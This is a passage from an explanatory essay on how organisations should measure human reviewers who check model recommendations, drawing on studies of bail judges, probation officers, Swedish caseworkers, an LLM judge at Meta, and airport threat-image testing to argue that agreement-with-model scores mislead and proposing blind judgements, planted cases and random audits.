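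*Constructing a Regional Slang Lexicon for Electricity Demands via Soft-Label Bidirectional Anchoring* (Chang, Shi and Zang, 2026) is an example of weaker evidence. Chang and colleagues used a small DeepSeek model to help pick out dialect words from customers' messages to a Chinese power company. DeepSeek's larger model then checked the resulting word list and found no mistakes. That could mean that the list was perfect or that the two related models classify dialect in the same way. Human experts labelled 46 items and agreed with the larger model on all of them, which is reassuring, but 46 agreements would still be possible if the true rate of disagreement were as high as 6%. Chang and colleagues also call the perfect result "degenerate", presumably because nearly all the items fell into one category, which would make it a poor test of whether the model would reject a wrong word. They leave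 a check with an unrelated model to future work.

A partial test needs no panel. Gorbett and colleagues asked the models about each claim and its opposite separately, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. A model that accepts both statements must be wrong about one of them, so if both models do this, they share an error, whichever statement is true. An insurer could ask its models whether a patient can safely go home and, separately, whether the patient still needs care in the nursing home.

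The test gives a minimum for the number of errors two models share. Suppose both models accept the false statement in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they also accept the true one. The test catches those 6 but misses the other 4, where both models reject the true statement, because that looks the same as a correct answer. On three of the datasets, after correcting for the models' tendency to answer yes, the test caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors. An insurer that finds many contradictions can therefore conclude that its audit is unsafe, but finding none is little evidence that the audit is safe.

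### A verdict or a reason to look again

An organisation can have someone look again at each case where the auditor and reviewer disagree, rather than count every mismatch as the reviewer's mistake, which is how the audit has worked so far. The auditor then doesn't need to be more accurate than the reviewer, provided their errors fall on different cases often enough to justify the extra reading. The insurer's expert and a 90% accurate auditor with unrelated errors would disagree on 124 cases. Rechecking those cases would lead a third reader to 27 of the expert's 30 errors, whereas counting them all as mistakes would put 97 undeserved marks against the expert.

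Essay exams have used models in this way. A person and a program trained on earlier human scores rate the essay separately. If their scores differ widely, another person reads the essay, but the gap doesn't in itself count against the first rater.

This check cannot catch a habit that the program has learned from the raters, such as rewarding length. If a rater gives a high score to a long, empty essay, the program probably will too, and nobody will read the essay again. A rater who gives it a low score will trigger a second reading, possibly by someone who also rewards length. If an exam board counted how often each rater triggered a second reading and held it against them, it would again be scoring raters by their agreement with the program.

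People who maintain datasets use the same approach to find mistakes in answer keys. In 2021 Northcutt and colleagues used a program to flag suspicious labels in well-known test sets, and people who checked the flagged labels found that only some were wrong. As with the flagged scans at the English hospital trust, such false alarms are acceptable when a flag only leads to a few minutes of reading, but not when it lowers someone's score.

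The person who rechecks a disputed case may not settle it either. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three academic urologists, using the same guidelines and transcripts, reached only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's flags were meaningful. If specialists disagree that much, an organisation should be able to record a disputed case as having no clear answer and leave it out of the reviewer's results.

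*Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes how Meta evaluates chatbots that answer customers on behalf of businesses. An AI judge and a human reviewer label each sampled conversation independently. If they agree, their label stands; otherwise, the conversation goes to a stronger reviewer, who sees both labels and the judge's reasoning and decides. More senior annotators audit a sample of decisions, and experts can overrule them.

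The first reviewer never sees the judge's answer, so it cannot anchor them, but the stronger reviewer does, and a well-written explanation might sway them, as it may have swayed the expert in the Redgrave study. The stronger reviewer also doesn't see the conversations that the judge and the first reviewer both got wrong, so the audits have to catch those. For this reason, Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend that auditors who have not seen the judge's verdict check a random sample of agreements.

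A disagreement in this system can mean that the reviewer made a mistake, that the judge made one, or that the guidelines are unclear. Meta corrects the reviewer in the first case, works on the judge in the second and writes new guidelines in the third. When accuracy drops, Meta investigates both the reviewers and the judge before deciding what caused the drop. On one product, such an investigation helped the process catch 80% of failed conversations, up from 58%. To rate individual reviewers, Meta mixes separate test cases with settled answers into their normal work.

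The AI judge's record shows that it would have been a poor standard for grading reviewers. Luo and Gao measure the net detection rate, which is the share of real problems a judge or reviewer catches minus the share of sound conversations it wrongly flags. A perfect judge scores 1 and a judge that guesses scores 0. The AI judge had been in use for more than a year before anyone measured its rate against independent auditors' labels. It scored −0.022 on whether a failure was the chatbot's fault, even though every check on its individual parts had looked acceptable. If Meta had graded its reviewers by their agreement with the judge on that question, their scores would have had almost nothing to do with their accuracy.

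After repeated audits and revisions, the judge reached 0.55 on that question, while people working alongside it reached 0.61. On whether the business had failed to supply the information the chatbot needed, the judge reached 0.69 and the people 0.55. Whether the judge or the people were the better standard would therefore have depended on the question, and nobody could have known which to use without the audits.

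Using the judge and a person together worked better than using either alone. For one chatbot, the judge was right about whether the customer's task was completed in 75.6% of conversations, a person in 67.9%, and the combined process in 82.1%. For another, the figures were 75.0%, 75.0% and 81.7%. These are observations from one company, without margins of error, and Luo and Gao do not claim that the results prove the process caused the improvement.

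They also found that agreement among reviewers can fall while their work improves. Reviewers who hardly ever report a problem agree with each other most of the time, and when they start finding more of the real problems, they agree less. Later in the audit, the human labels matched the auditors' labels on every question. Luo and Gao concluded that the audit could no longer measure the reviewers, so they did not report this as a perfect result and advised against publishing any figure for the reviewers from that point on.

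## The case for agreement scores, and the evidence on overrides

At Meta, neither the AI judge nor the people were better on every question. In other jobs, a model may be clearly better than most of the people who review its decisions. An agreement score could then improve decisions even though it counts the model's errors as right answers.

### How the score could help

Suppose a typical reviewer at the insurer overrides 100 of the model's 1,000 recommendations, correcting 30 mistakes and introducing 70. The model alone would get 900 claims right, but the overrides reduce that to 860. If an agreement score leads the reviewer to override half as often, with the same mix of good and bad changes, the reviewer corrects 15 fewer mistakes but introduces 35 fewer, so the total rises to 880.

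Scoring reviewers by their agreement with the model works if the managers are right that most overrides are wrong, even if they don't know which ones.

Research on prediction suggests that this is a reasonable bet. *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) reviews more than 60 years of studies comparing professionals' unstructured judgement with statistical tools, which combine a fixed list of facts the same way every time. The tools consistently predicted better. But those studies compared people's judgement with the tools', whereas a reviewer who overrides a model has already seen its answer. The reviewer may also know something the model doesn't, such as that the patient lives up two flights of stairs. Assessing the bet therefore requires evidence about overrides themselves.

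Consistency is another reason to reward agreement. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States. A rota largely determined who heard which case, so the judges saw similar defendants. Yet some judges released little more than 70% of them and others more than 95%, so whether a defendant waited for trial at home or in jail depended partly on who was on duty. If every judge had followed the same tool, two defendants with the same record would have received the same decision.

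### Probation officers and a risk tool

Cohen and colleagues examined overrides in the cases of 259,571 people supervised by US federal probation officers. The officers use a tool that scores 15 factors, such as criminal history, employment and drug use, and places each person in one of four risk levels, which guide how closely the officer supervises them. An officer can change the level with a supervisor's approval, and did so for 10.6% of people, nearly always raising it.

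Some of these were policy overrides, which the rules allow for particular groups, mainly people convicted of sex offences. The others were discretionary overrides, for which officers gave their own reasons. The researchers compared how well the original and adjusted levels predicted rearrest within two years. They used AUC, which measures how well a model ranks people and is 0.50 for random guessing.

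| Type of override | People | AUC of the tool's level | AUC of the adjusted level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex-offender policy | 12,321 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Other policy | 1,931 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Discretionary | 13,228 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| All overrides | 27,480 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

The sex-offender policy accounts for much of the drop from 0.67 to 0.56, so the drop is weaker evidence against human judgement than it looks. Officers moved 93% of the people in that group to the highest level, and a level that nearly everyone shares can't predict who will be arrested. This is evidence against a blunt rule, and it also complicates the argument from consistency, because the most uniform overrides predicted worst.

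The policy may not have been meant to predict arrests in general. It recommended the highest level at first, while the officer assessed how dangerous the person was. The study counted arrests for any felony or misdemeanour, so it can't show whether this precaution prevented serious sexual offences.

The discretionary overrides are better evidence about judgement, and they also made prediction worse, though by less. They put 5,169 people at the second-lowest level, nearly all of whom the tool had rated low-risk. Police rearrested 7.6% of them. That is close to the 7.4% for everyone in the discretionary group whom the tool had rated low-risk, and far below the 20.6% for those the tool itself had placed at the second-lowest level. The officers seem to have greatly overestimated the risk these people posed.

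*Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision* (Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten, 2016) sorted the written explanations officers gave for discretionary overrides of a risk tool in an earlier set of 58,524 assessments. About a third mentioned substance abuse, and others mentioned employment or criminal history. The tool already counts all three, so these officers may have been counting the same fact twice. Some explanations mentioned electronic monitoring or financial penalties, which make more work for an officer but don't necessarily make a person more dangerous.

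Most of the other studies that Cohen and colleagues review also found that overrides made predictions less accurate. In one Canadian study, this happened even though most overrides lowered the risk level, so excessive caution can't be the whole explanation. In a study of 11,008 young people in Ohio, the drop in accuracy could have been due to chance.

### Overrides that change the outcome

The arrest rates may also have been low because close supervision prevented the arrests that the officers feared, just as a nurse who acts on a model's warning can make the warning look wrong.

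Cohen and colleagues reject this explanation because the overall arrest rate was 15.0% under both the original and the adjusted levels. But both rates cover the same 27,480 people, sorted in two ways, so they would be identical however well or badly the supervision had worked.

Evidence from Georgia suggests that closer supervision prevents some arrests. In *Striking a Balance*, Assamidanov and Powell (2023) studied parolees whose risk scores fell near the cut-offs between supervision levels. They treated the assignment of parole officers as random so they could estimate the effect of having an officer more inclined to override. Stricter supervision than the tool recommended reduced arrests over three years. More lenient supervision had no significant effect on arrests, so those overrides may have saved officers' time without leading to many more arrests.

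An agreement score would have penalised both kinds of override. But the result doesn't show that the officers chose the right people to supervise more closely. If close supervision helps almost everyone, the officers could have picked people at random and still reduced arrests.

The effect of stricter supervision also seems too small to fully explain the federal officers' results. In Georgia's raw figures, police arrested 55% of parolees whose officers had chosen stricter supervision and 62% of those whose officers had followed the tool. Some of that gap may reflect differences between the groups. Supervision would have had to prevent nearly two-thirds of arrests to explain why the federal arrest rate was 7.6% and not 20.6%. Supervision probably explains some of the difference, but the officers' errors probably explain more.

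### Bail judges compared with their tool

Angelova and colleagues had to deal with selective labels, since nobody can observe how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released. The rota gave them a way round the problem:

1. Take all the defendants whose risk scores fall below a chosen cut-off.
2. For each judge, record what share of these defendants the judge released, and how many of those released missed court or were arrested for a new crime.
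3. Plot the judges on a graph and extend the trend to a judge who releases everyone in the group. This estimates the misconduct rate if the court had released everyone below the cut-off, as the tool would have done.
4. Repeat this for other cut-offs, and compare each judge with the tool at the cut-off that releases the same share of defendants.

The last step makes the comparison fair. A strict judge might otherwise look skilled just because he or she released fewer people.

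The judges departed from the tool's recommendation in 18% of 37,855 cases. Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if the tool had chosen the same number of people to release. About 90% of the judges did worse than the tool and 10% did better. An estimated 69% did worse than random choice, though the margin of error is wide.

The judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released missed court or were arrested again. The researchers estimate that the rate would have been 14.7% if the judges had released everyone. On these figures, the defendants the judges jailed were safer on average than those they released.

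A judge might reply that preventing violence matters more than getting people to court on time. But the results were similar when the researchers counted only arrests for violent crimes, and when they weighted each offence by its cost to society. The law in that city also requires bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so they can't easily say they were pursuing some other aim.

### Swedish caseworkers compared with an algorithm

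Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, applied the same method to Sweden's Public Employment Service. An algorithm predicts which unemployed people will soon find work without help and recommends that the others join a programme such as coaching or training. Jobseekers book a time for a remote meeting without knowing which caseworker they will get, so the assignment is as good as random. The study covers 130,705 decisions by 892 caseworkers in 2022. On average, the caseworkers departed from the recommendation in 13.5% of cases.

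Rambjer measured the share of people each caseworker left to search alone who were in full-time work within six months. A caseworker who is good at spotting who needs no help should have a high rate. The caseworkers' rate was 1.3 percentage points lower than the algorithm's would have been if it had left the same share of people to search alone. Only 20% of caseworkers did better than the algorithm.

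The agency had also made its own algorithm worse by using cut-offs that depended on how long a person had been out of work, which changed the order in which people qualified for help. Only 4.8% of caseworkers did better than the algorithm's original ranking.

This algorithm was not especially good. By the agency's own figures, it classified 68% of people correctly, compared with 57% for random classification. The agency had trained it on flawed records. When staff checked case files by hand, 20% to 25% contained a note about a job or a course that was missing from the database. The agency replaced the algorithm in 2023. If a tool this weak can outperform four-fifths of trained staff, the case for agreement scores looks stronger.

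However, the harm from overriding was small. Overriding the algorithm at the average rate, rather than never, lowered full-time employment after six months by about 1.4 percentage points, and there was no clear difference after a year. Most caseworkers also did better than random assignment, so their judgement had some value.

### A trial in which agreement rose and accuracy didn't

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides after an arrest whether to require cash bail or release the person without a deposit. In a random half of 1,891 first-arrest cases, the judge saw a recommendation from a tool that uses the person's age and criminal history.

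Seeing the recommendation made the judge agree with it about 5.6 percentage points more often but did not detectably improve the judge's accuracy at predicting who would be arrested again. Under an agreement score, this change would have counted as an improvement.

People may follow a recommendation for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Recommendations to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. The pattern was consistent with the recommendations changing the consequences judges face for certain decisions. For example, a release that went wrong may be easier to defend if the tool had recommended it. An agreement score would give judges another such reason to agree.

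The researchers in Dane County also estimated that the tool, deciding alone, would have imposed cash bail on more people who would not have been arrested again. It is unclear whether the tool would have made more mistakes overall, because nobody knows how the people who had to pay bail would have behaved without bail. The judge was clearly preferable if an unnecessary bail order is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new arrest. The tool was not clearly preferable at any ratio the researchers tried.

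The researchers also tested Llama 3, a language model, and it too was harsher than the judge. Llama 3 is old, and a current model might do better. The results are interim, from about 40% of the trial's cases, and the researchers offer them as an illustration of their method.

The Dane County and mid-Atlantic city studies tested different things, which may be why their results seem to conflict. Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the tool at the judge's own release rate, which tests how well the tool ranks people by risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluated the tool's recommendations as they stood, so they also tested where it draws the line between release and bail, which can be wrong even when the ranking is good.

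An agreement score rewards reviewers for following the model's recommendations. In the mid-Atlantic city, following them would probably have helped. Following every recommendation would have released slightly more than 80% of defendants, with an estimated misconduct rate of 13.8% instead of 15.9%. In Dane County, it would have led to more unnecessary bail. An organisation that knows only that its model ranks cases well can't tell which of these results to expect.

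### Call screeners who noticed wrong scores

A software fault at the Allegheny County child-abuse hotline made it possible to test whether staff can recognise a bad recommendation. The fault fed wrong data into the county's risk tool, so call screeners sometimes saw the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied 11,802 referrals.

The tool flagged some high-scoring calls for mandatory investigation, and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to drop one. Screeners investigated 66% of all the flagged calls, but only 57% of those flagged by mistake. They were better at catching the tool's errors when the displayed score was too low. Among calls with displayed scores between 11 and 15 out of 20, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the others.

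A "wrong" score here is one that differs from the tool's own corrected score, which could itself be mistaken. The decisions of the social workers who then visited the families provide a further check. In that same range of scores, they opened a case for more than half of the families whose score had been too low and for 15% of the others, so the screeners had evidently noticed a real difference between the two groups.

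The reviewers had the advantage of hearing the call itself and being able to look up the family's history in the county's records, where the facts that the tool had missed were still correct. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. Even so, they investigated most of the wrongly flagged calls. None of this shows that they would catch an error when the data are right but the model's prediction is wrong.

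Even so, an agreement score based on the displayed scores would have penalised the screeners for their best decisions and discouraged them from correcting the tool when it most needed correcting.

### Fairness between groups

Some overrides reduce unequal treatment. In the mid-Atlantic city, about a third of the judges treated white and non-white defendants who posed the same risk more equally than the tool did. The judges who were more accurate than the tool also tended to be fairer.

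In Sweden, the algorithm recommended programmes for 16.1% of immigrants and 6.6% of people born in the country, a bigger gap than their job prospects justified. Caseworkers' changes brought the figures to 15.3% and 12.7%. The extra places may not have helped the Swedish-born jobseekers much, though. Their employment fell as caseworkers departed more from the algorithm, while immigrants' employment showed no clear change.

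Overrides can also widen racial gaps. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on bail in Kentucky, where judges overrode the tool's low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. In Georgia, white parolees made up 43% of those whose officers followed the tool but 35% of those whose officers chose stricter supervision. An agreement score discourages overrides that widen gaps as well as those that narrow them.

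Following a tool also does not guarantee that people in the same position get the same answer. Sweden's algorithm lacked good data on individuals and relied heavily on the average income, education and unemployment in a person's postcode area, so it was poor at distinguishing between neighbours with different prospects. The agency also changed its cut-offs on 8 September 2022. Someone who had been unemployed for 200 days and scored just above the old cut-off would have been told to search for work alone in August but recommended for a programme in October. A caseworker who made the same decision in both months would have lost a mark for disagreeing with the tool in one of them.

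### From the average to the individual

All these researchers compared people and tools with later outcomes, such as an arrest, a job or a social worker's visit, whereas an agreement score compares them only with each other. The judges in the mid-Atlantic city followed their tool in 82% of cases, and most of them performed worse than the tool. The judge in Dane County agreed with the tool in slightly less than 70% of cases and imposed less unnecessary bail than the tool would have. The comparison is rough because the tools and decisions differ, but a manager looking only at agreement would have mistakenly worried about the Dane County court instead of the mid-Atlantic one.

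An average also hides the people whose overrides help. Suppose the insurer has ten reviewers who each handle 1,000 claims and override the model on 100. Nine of them correct 30 mistakes and introduce 70, like the typical reviewer described earlier. The tenth corrects 80 and introduces 20. All ten have an agreement score of 90%. The table shows the results under different rules, assuming that scoring would halve each reviewer's overrides.

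| Rule | Correct decisions out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Anyone may override, with no score | 8,700 |
| Anyone may override, with an agreement score | 8,850 |
| Nobody may override | 9,000 |
| Only the tenth reviewer may override | 9,060 |

The score improves decisions here, as its defenders would expect, but banning overrides would improve them more. If most overrides do harm, that supports ending most reviews more than it supports scoring the reviewers.

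The law may not allow an organisation to end human reviews. Rambjer notes that rules in the EU and the US require people to keep the final say over most public-sector algorithms. An agency that keeps its reviewers for this reason, and then pressures them to agree with the model, still pays for the reviews but loses much of their benefit.

The best reviewers are hard to identify by how often they agree with a model. Angelova and colleagues found no significant link between how often a judge overrode the tool and how well the judge performed. The better and worse judges also overrode it for defendants who looked similar on paper. They seem to have differed in how they used information the tool didn't have. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the worse judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The worse judges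 were also more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing that someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

These differences were more than luck. When the first half of a judge's cases predicted a misconduct rate one percentage point higher than the tool's, the judge's rate in the second half was on average about 0.7 points higher. Even with hundreds of cases per judge, though, the estimates were usually too imprecise to tell reliably how good any one judge was. An employer with less data would find it even harder to decide whose overrides to trust.

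### Aims that the model doesn't share

The Swedish algorithm predicts who will find work without help, not who would benefit most from a programme. A man with poor prospects might gain nothing from interview coaching, while a woman with better prospects might need only a short course to get a job. A caseworker who sends her on the course and leaves him to search alone has a sensible reason for departing from the algorithm.

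There is little sign that this worked, since total employment after six months fell as caseworkers departed more from the algorithm. But training can take more than a year to improve employment, and Rambjer could follow people for only about a year.

Caseworkers overrode the algorithm for many different reasons. They had to record a reason whenever the algorithm recommended help with job hunting and they decided against it. The most common was that the person already had some work or was about to start a job. In 448 cases, the person sat on a company's board, and in another 295 they were already getting help from an organisation funded by employers and unions. The agency's guidelines list both as grounds for ineligibility, so an agreement score would have counted each of these decisions as an error even though the caseworkers were following the guidelines.

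In 195 cases, the jobseeker had declined to take part. The agency tells caseworkers to consider jobseekers' wishes, but caseworkers may still insist. Six months later, the share of these people in full-time work was 32 percentage points lower than random assignment would have produced. Respecting their wishes may have been a mistake, or letting adults make their own decisions may have been worth the lower employment. Neither the agreement score nor the employment figures can show which is right.

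Rambjer argues that such aims must help explain why caseworkers did worse than the algorithm, along with poor prediction. When caseworkers cited a person's good job prospects, the employment rate was 6.8 percentage points above the rate for random assignment, which suggests that they could predict reasonably well. But caseworkers could predict better than chance and still worse than the algorithm, so poor prediction could explain more of the gap than Rambjer allows.

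### What an arrest measures

An arrest is also an imperfect sign of a crime. If the police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily than another, its residents are more likely to be arrested for the same behaviour. A tool trained on arrests will rate them as riskier, and it will look accurate in a study that counts arrests. A probation officer who allows for the heavier policing will look like a poor judge of risk in the same study.

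This problem affects the federal study most, because its only outcome was a new arrest. It affects the study of bail judges less, because Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they counted only missed court dates, which depend much less on where the police patrol. Uneven policing is therefore unlikely to explain why so few of those judges did better than their tool.

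## Measuring reviewers without assuming the model is right

Researchers could check the overrides of bail judges and Swedish caseworkers against later records of arrests or jobs. The insurer has no such records for the patients it refuses, so it needs another source of right answers. It also needs to separately measure each reviewer's correct override rate, r, and wrong override rate, s.

### A blind first judgement

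The simplest change is to show the model's recommendation only after the reviewer has read the file and recorded a decision. The software locks that first decision. After seeing the recommendation, the reviewer can enter a revised decision, and the software saves both versions.

These records show how often a reviewer switches to the model's answer. In ordinary exposed review, those switches can't be distinguished from honest agreement. The records don't show who was right, so the insurer also needs an answer key for at least some cases.

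*QuasiLeak-Bench* (2026) followed this procedure in a test of privacy screening. Four reviewers read 50 messages each and marked groups of clues that gave away something the sender wanted to hide. For example, someone writing to a guest house might ask for a fridge that stays cold, a juice box by the bed and the grams of carbohydrate in each meal. No single request reveals much, but together they suggest diabetes. After submitting their answers, the reviewers saw Claude Opus 5's answers and could revise their own.

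On a scale where 100 is perfect, the reviewers scored 23.0 alone and 53.7 after seeing the model's answers. The model alone scored 60.1. The messages contained 126 groups of clues that the reviewers should have reported:

| | Groups the model found | Groups the model missed |
|---|---|---|
| In the reviewers' final answers | 80 | 2 |
| Not in their final answers | 14 | 30 |

The reviewers corrected 2 of the model's 32 omissions, so r is about 6%, and lost 14 of its 94 finds, so s is about 15%.

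The blind answers suggest that r was only 6% because the reviewers had missed most of the same groups as the model, not because they rubber-stamped its answers. They had found 45 groups on their own and kept 43 of them. The model missed 32 groups, and only 2 of those appear in the final answers. Since the reviewers gave up only 2 of their own finds, they can have found at most 4 of the 32 alone, so they had missed at least 28 before the model could influence them. Telling these reviewers to trust the model less would have achieved little, because they had found so few of the groups it missed. The model's answer may still have discouraged them from taking a second look.

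The reviewers and the model also tended to miss the same groups. The reviewers, working blind, found at least 44% of the groups that the model found but at most 13% of those it missed.

The researchers did the reviewing themselves, and language models wrote the messages and checked that the clues revealed the secret. The answer key may therefore favour models, and the reviewers might have done better on human-written messages.

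A blind first judgement is only useful if the reviewer makes a real effort. Someone who knows that the model's answer is coming may just enter a quick guess. Deciding first may also change how people use the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* lists cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they accept an answer, among the methods that have improved reliance on AI. Reviewers may therefore catch more errors under this procedure than in ordinary exposed review, so if an insurer tests them this way for one month, the results may not describe their work in the other eleven months.

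### Giving up a right answer

Reviewers can fail to correct a model because they never saw the error, or because they saw it and then deferred. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposes two rates that use the reviewer's first judgement to separate these causes. Relative self-reliance is how often the reviewer kept their answer when they were right at first and the model was wrong. Relative AI reliance is how often the reviewer switched to the model's answer when they were wrong at first and the model was right.

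Suppose the insurer's expert and its weak reviewer each judge the 1,000 claims before and after seeing the model's recommendations, and each ends up correcting 73 of the model's 100 errors.

| | Expert | Weak reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Model errors the reviewer judged correctly at first | 97 | 80 |
| Model errors the reviewer corrected in the end | 73 | 73 |
| Correct override rate (r) | 73% | 73% |
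| Relative self-reliance | 75% | 91% |

The expert gave up 24 right answers. The weak reviewer gave up only 7, but never spotted the other 20 errors. The expert needs to stick with their initial answers more often, while the weak reviewer needs training, and a manager could not tell from r alone which of these a reviewer needs.

A simpler measure is the switch fraction, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines as the share of initial disagreements in which the person switched to the system's answer. The expert initially disagrees with the model on 124 claims. If the expert makes 24 harmful switches and also switches on 18 of the 27 claims where the model was right, the switch fraction is 42 out of 124, or 34%. That figure counts harmful and helpful switches alike. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) similarly notes that such measures describe how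 much people rely on AI, and that it is harder to measure whether they were right to rely on it.

Schemmer and colleagues measured their two rates in 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them. People kept 72% of their right answers when the AI was wrong, but adopted its answer only 30% of the time when they were wrong and it was right. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised the second rate to 39% but did not clearly change the first.

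Both rates leave out every case where the reviewer's first judgement matched the model's, because nobody can tell whether the reviewer relied on the model there, so they miss errors the reviewer and the model both made. They can also depend on very few cases. In the privacy test, the reviewers were right and the model wrong on at most four groups, far too few to estimate self-reliance.

Even without a first judgement, comparing r with s shows whether reviewers can tell good recommendations from bad. Someone who overrides at random will have the same r and s, so the gap between them measures discernment. In Mishra and colleagues' experiment on used cars, the gap was 11.6 points for people who saw only the AI's overall verdict and 12.8 points for those who also saw separate verdicts and explanations. Because the gaps were so similar and the AI was usually right, the second group's higher accuracy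 came almost entirely from overriding less often.

Researchers haven't settled on one set of measures. Of the 22 studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, ten measured over-reliance and under-reliance from the final decisions, ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach, and two used a scheme that also classifies cases where a person's first judgement matched the advice. Twenty of the 22 tested novices, so it is unclear what values to expect from professionals.

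### Planting cases with known answers

To measure r, the insurer needs recommendations that it knows are wrong. A quality team can take old files that a panel has settled, attach the model's original recommendation to each, and plant the files in the day's work. The team then measures r on the files where the model was wrong and s on the rest. The software has to stop any decision on a planted file from reaching a patient.

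Airports have tested security screeners in a similar way for many years. Screeners search X-rays of bags for weapons that almost never appear, so software adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to between 1% and 4% of the X-rays. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and immediately learns whether it was planted. The European Union requires extra training for screeners who find too few of the planted images.

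In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed nearly 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years, to find out how many images it takes to score one person fairly. They measured this by reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners rather than luck. They recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally above 0.9, when a score has consequences for the person.

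In the first six months, 159 images per screener were enough for 0.8 and 357 for 0.9. By the last six months, the numbers had roughly doubled to 324 and 728, and no screener had seen 728. By then, screeners were finding so many of the images that their scores bunched near the top. They may have become more skilled or come to recognise the images, but the data can't show which.

Screeners' scores on planted images predicted how well they detected real objects. The airport sent people through security with hidden weapons, and screeners caught 79% of the weapons in the 1,184 tests analysed. A screener whose score was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of catching a weapon, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%. But screeners found a smaller share of the hidden weapons than of the planted images, so the score is better for comparing screeners than for estimating how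 many real weapons they would catch.

Reviewers may also recognise planted cases. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked screeners to rate a representative sample of planted images, and the screeners reported visible artefacts in 24% of them. Reviewers might recognise a planted insurance file by an old form or a retired doctor's name.

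The airport's score has another weakness, since a screener who flagged every bag would find every planted weapon. Similarly, a reviewer who overrode every recommendation would have an r of 100%, so the insurer also has to plant correct recommendations.

*Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends a large library of images that represent the objects screeners need to find. A comparable library is harder for an insurer to build than for an airport, which can X-ray any weapon. The insurer's quality team can plant only model errors that somebody has already noticed, and those are probably easier to spot than the rest. A planted file also can't test whether a reviewer would have phoned the physiotherapist.

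Planting wrong recommendations also makes errors more common, and people find common targets more often than rare ones. If the model is wrong on 1% of claims and the insurer plants wrong recommendations in another 3%, reviewers will meet errors about four times as often and may become more alert. Greater alertness is good for patients, and it is part of the reason airports plant images, but r may fall again once the planting stops.

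### Re-examining a random sample

Only a check of real work can reveal errors that nobody has noticed. The insurer gives its panel a random sample of finished claims, without the model's recommendation or the reviewer's decision. The sample has to include claims on which the two agreed, because rechecking only the overrides repeats the mistake of discrepant analysis. Comparing the panel's answers with the records gives the accuracy of the model and of the reviewer, as well as r and s.

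The panel shouldn't see other hints either. In Mishra and colleagues' experiment, for example, the experts who set the answers couldn't see the car-sales website's price rating for each advertisement. A claims file may contain a similar hint, such as a letter telling the patient that the insurer has refused the claim.

*QuasiLeak-Bench* shows why cases that nobody disputes are worth checking. A panel of language models accepted most of its messages automatically, and human reviewers then audited 400 of those. The reviewers accepted more than 80% of the evidence in them, which is reasonable for a subjective task but leaves up to a fifth of the evidence in doubt. The researchers would have missed this if they had checked only the messages on which the models were undecided.

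The main drawback is the number of claims the panel must re-examine, which rises as the model improves. Suppose the insurer buys a model that is right on 99% of claims. If the panel re-examines 1,000 of one reviewer's claims, it will find about 10 model errors. If the reviewer corrected 7 of them, the estimate of r is 70%, but the 95% interval, the range of true rates reasonably consistent with that result, runs from 35% to 93%. The reviewer could be excellent or could be missing most of the errors.

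| Claims the panel reads | Model errors found | Errors the reviewer corrected | 95% interval for r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 7 | 35% to 93% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 70 | 60% to 79% |
| 20,000 | 200 | 140 | 63% to 76% |

At 20 minutes a file, measuring a single reviewer would take one doctor about two months of full-time work for the number of files in the first row, and more than a year and a half for the number in the second.

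The wrong override rate is much easier to estimate. The same 1,000 claims include about 990 right recommendations. If the reviewer changed 20 of them, s is 2%, with an interval from about 1% to 3%. An organisation with a very good model can therefore learn how often a reviewer changes right recommendations much sooner than it can learn how many errors the reviewer catches.

Choosing the sample more carefully helps, but the estimate remains imprecise. Suppose the reviewer has handled 10,000 claims and overridden the model on 270. The panel could read all 270 overrides and a random 730 of the agreements, then count each sampled agreement about 13 times to represent the ones it didn't read. Unlike discrepant analysis, this method isn't biased. If the panel finds 70 correct overrides and 2 errors among the agreements, the estimate of r is about 72%. But the interval still runs from roughly 42%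 to 96%, because the estimate depends so heavily on those two errors.

The insurer can learn more from the same effort by pooling the reviewers' results. If the panel reads 1,000 claims from each of 20 reviewers, it will find about 200 model errors, enough to estimate the team's average r to within about seven points but not to show which reviewers are below average. To compare individuals, the insurer could plant 100 wrong recommendations in each reviewer's work over a year, which would give every reviewer an interval as narrow as the one in the second row of the table. The random sample would still be useful because it measures the team on real errors, while the planted files test reviewers only on errors that somebody has already found.

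### Waiting for the outcome

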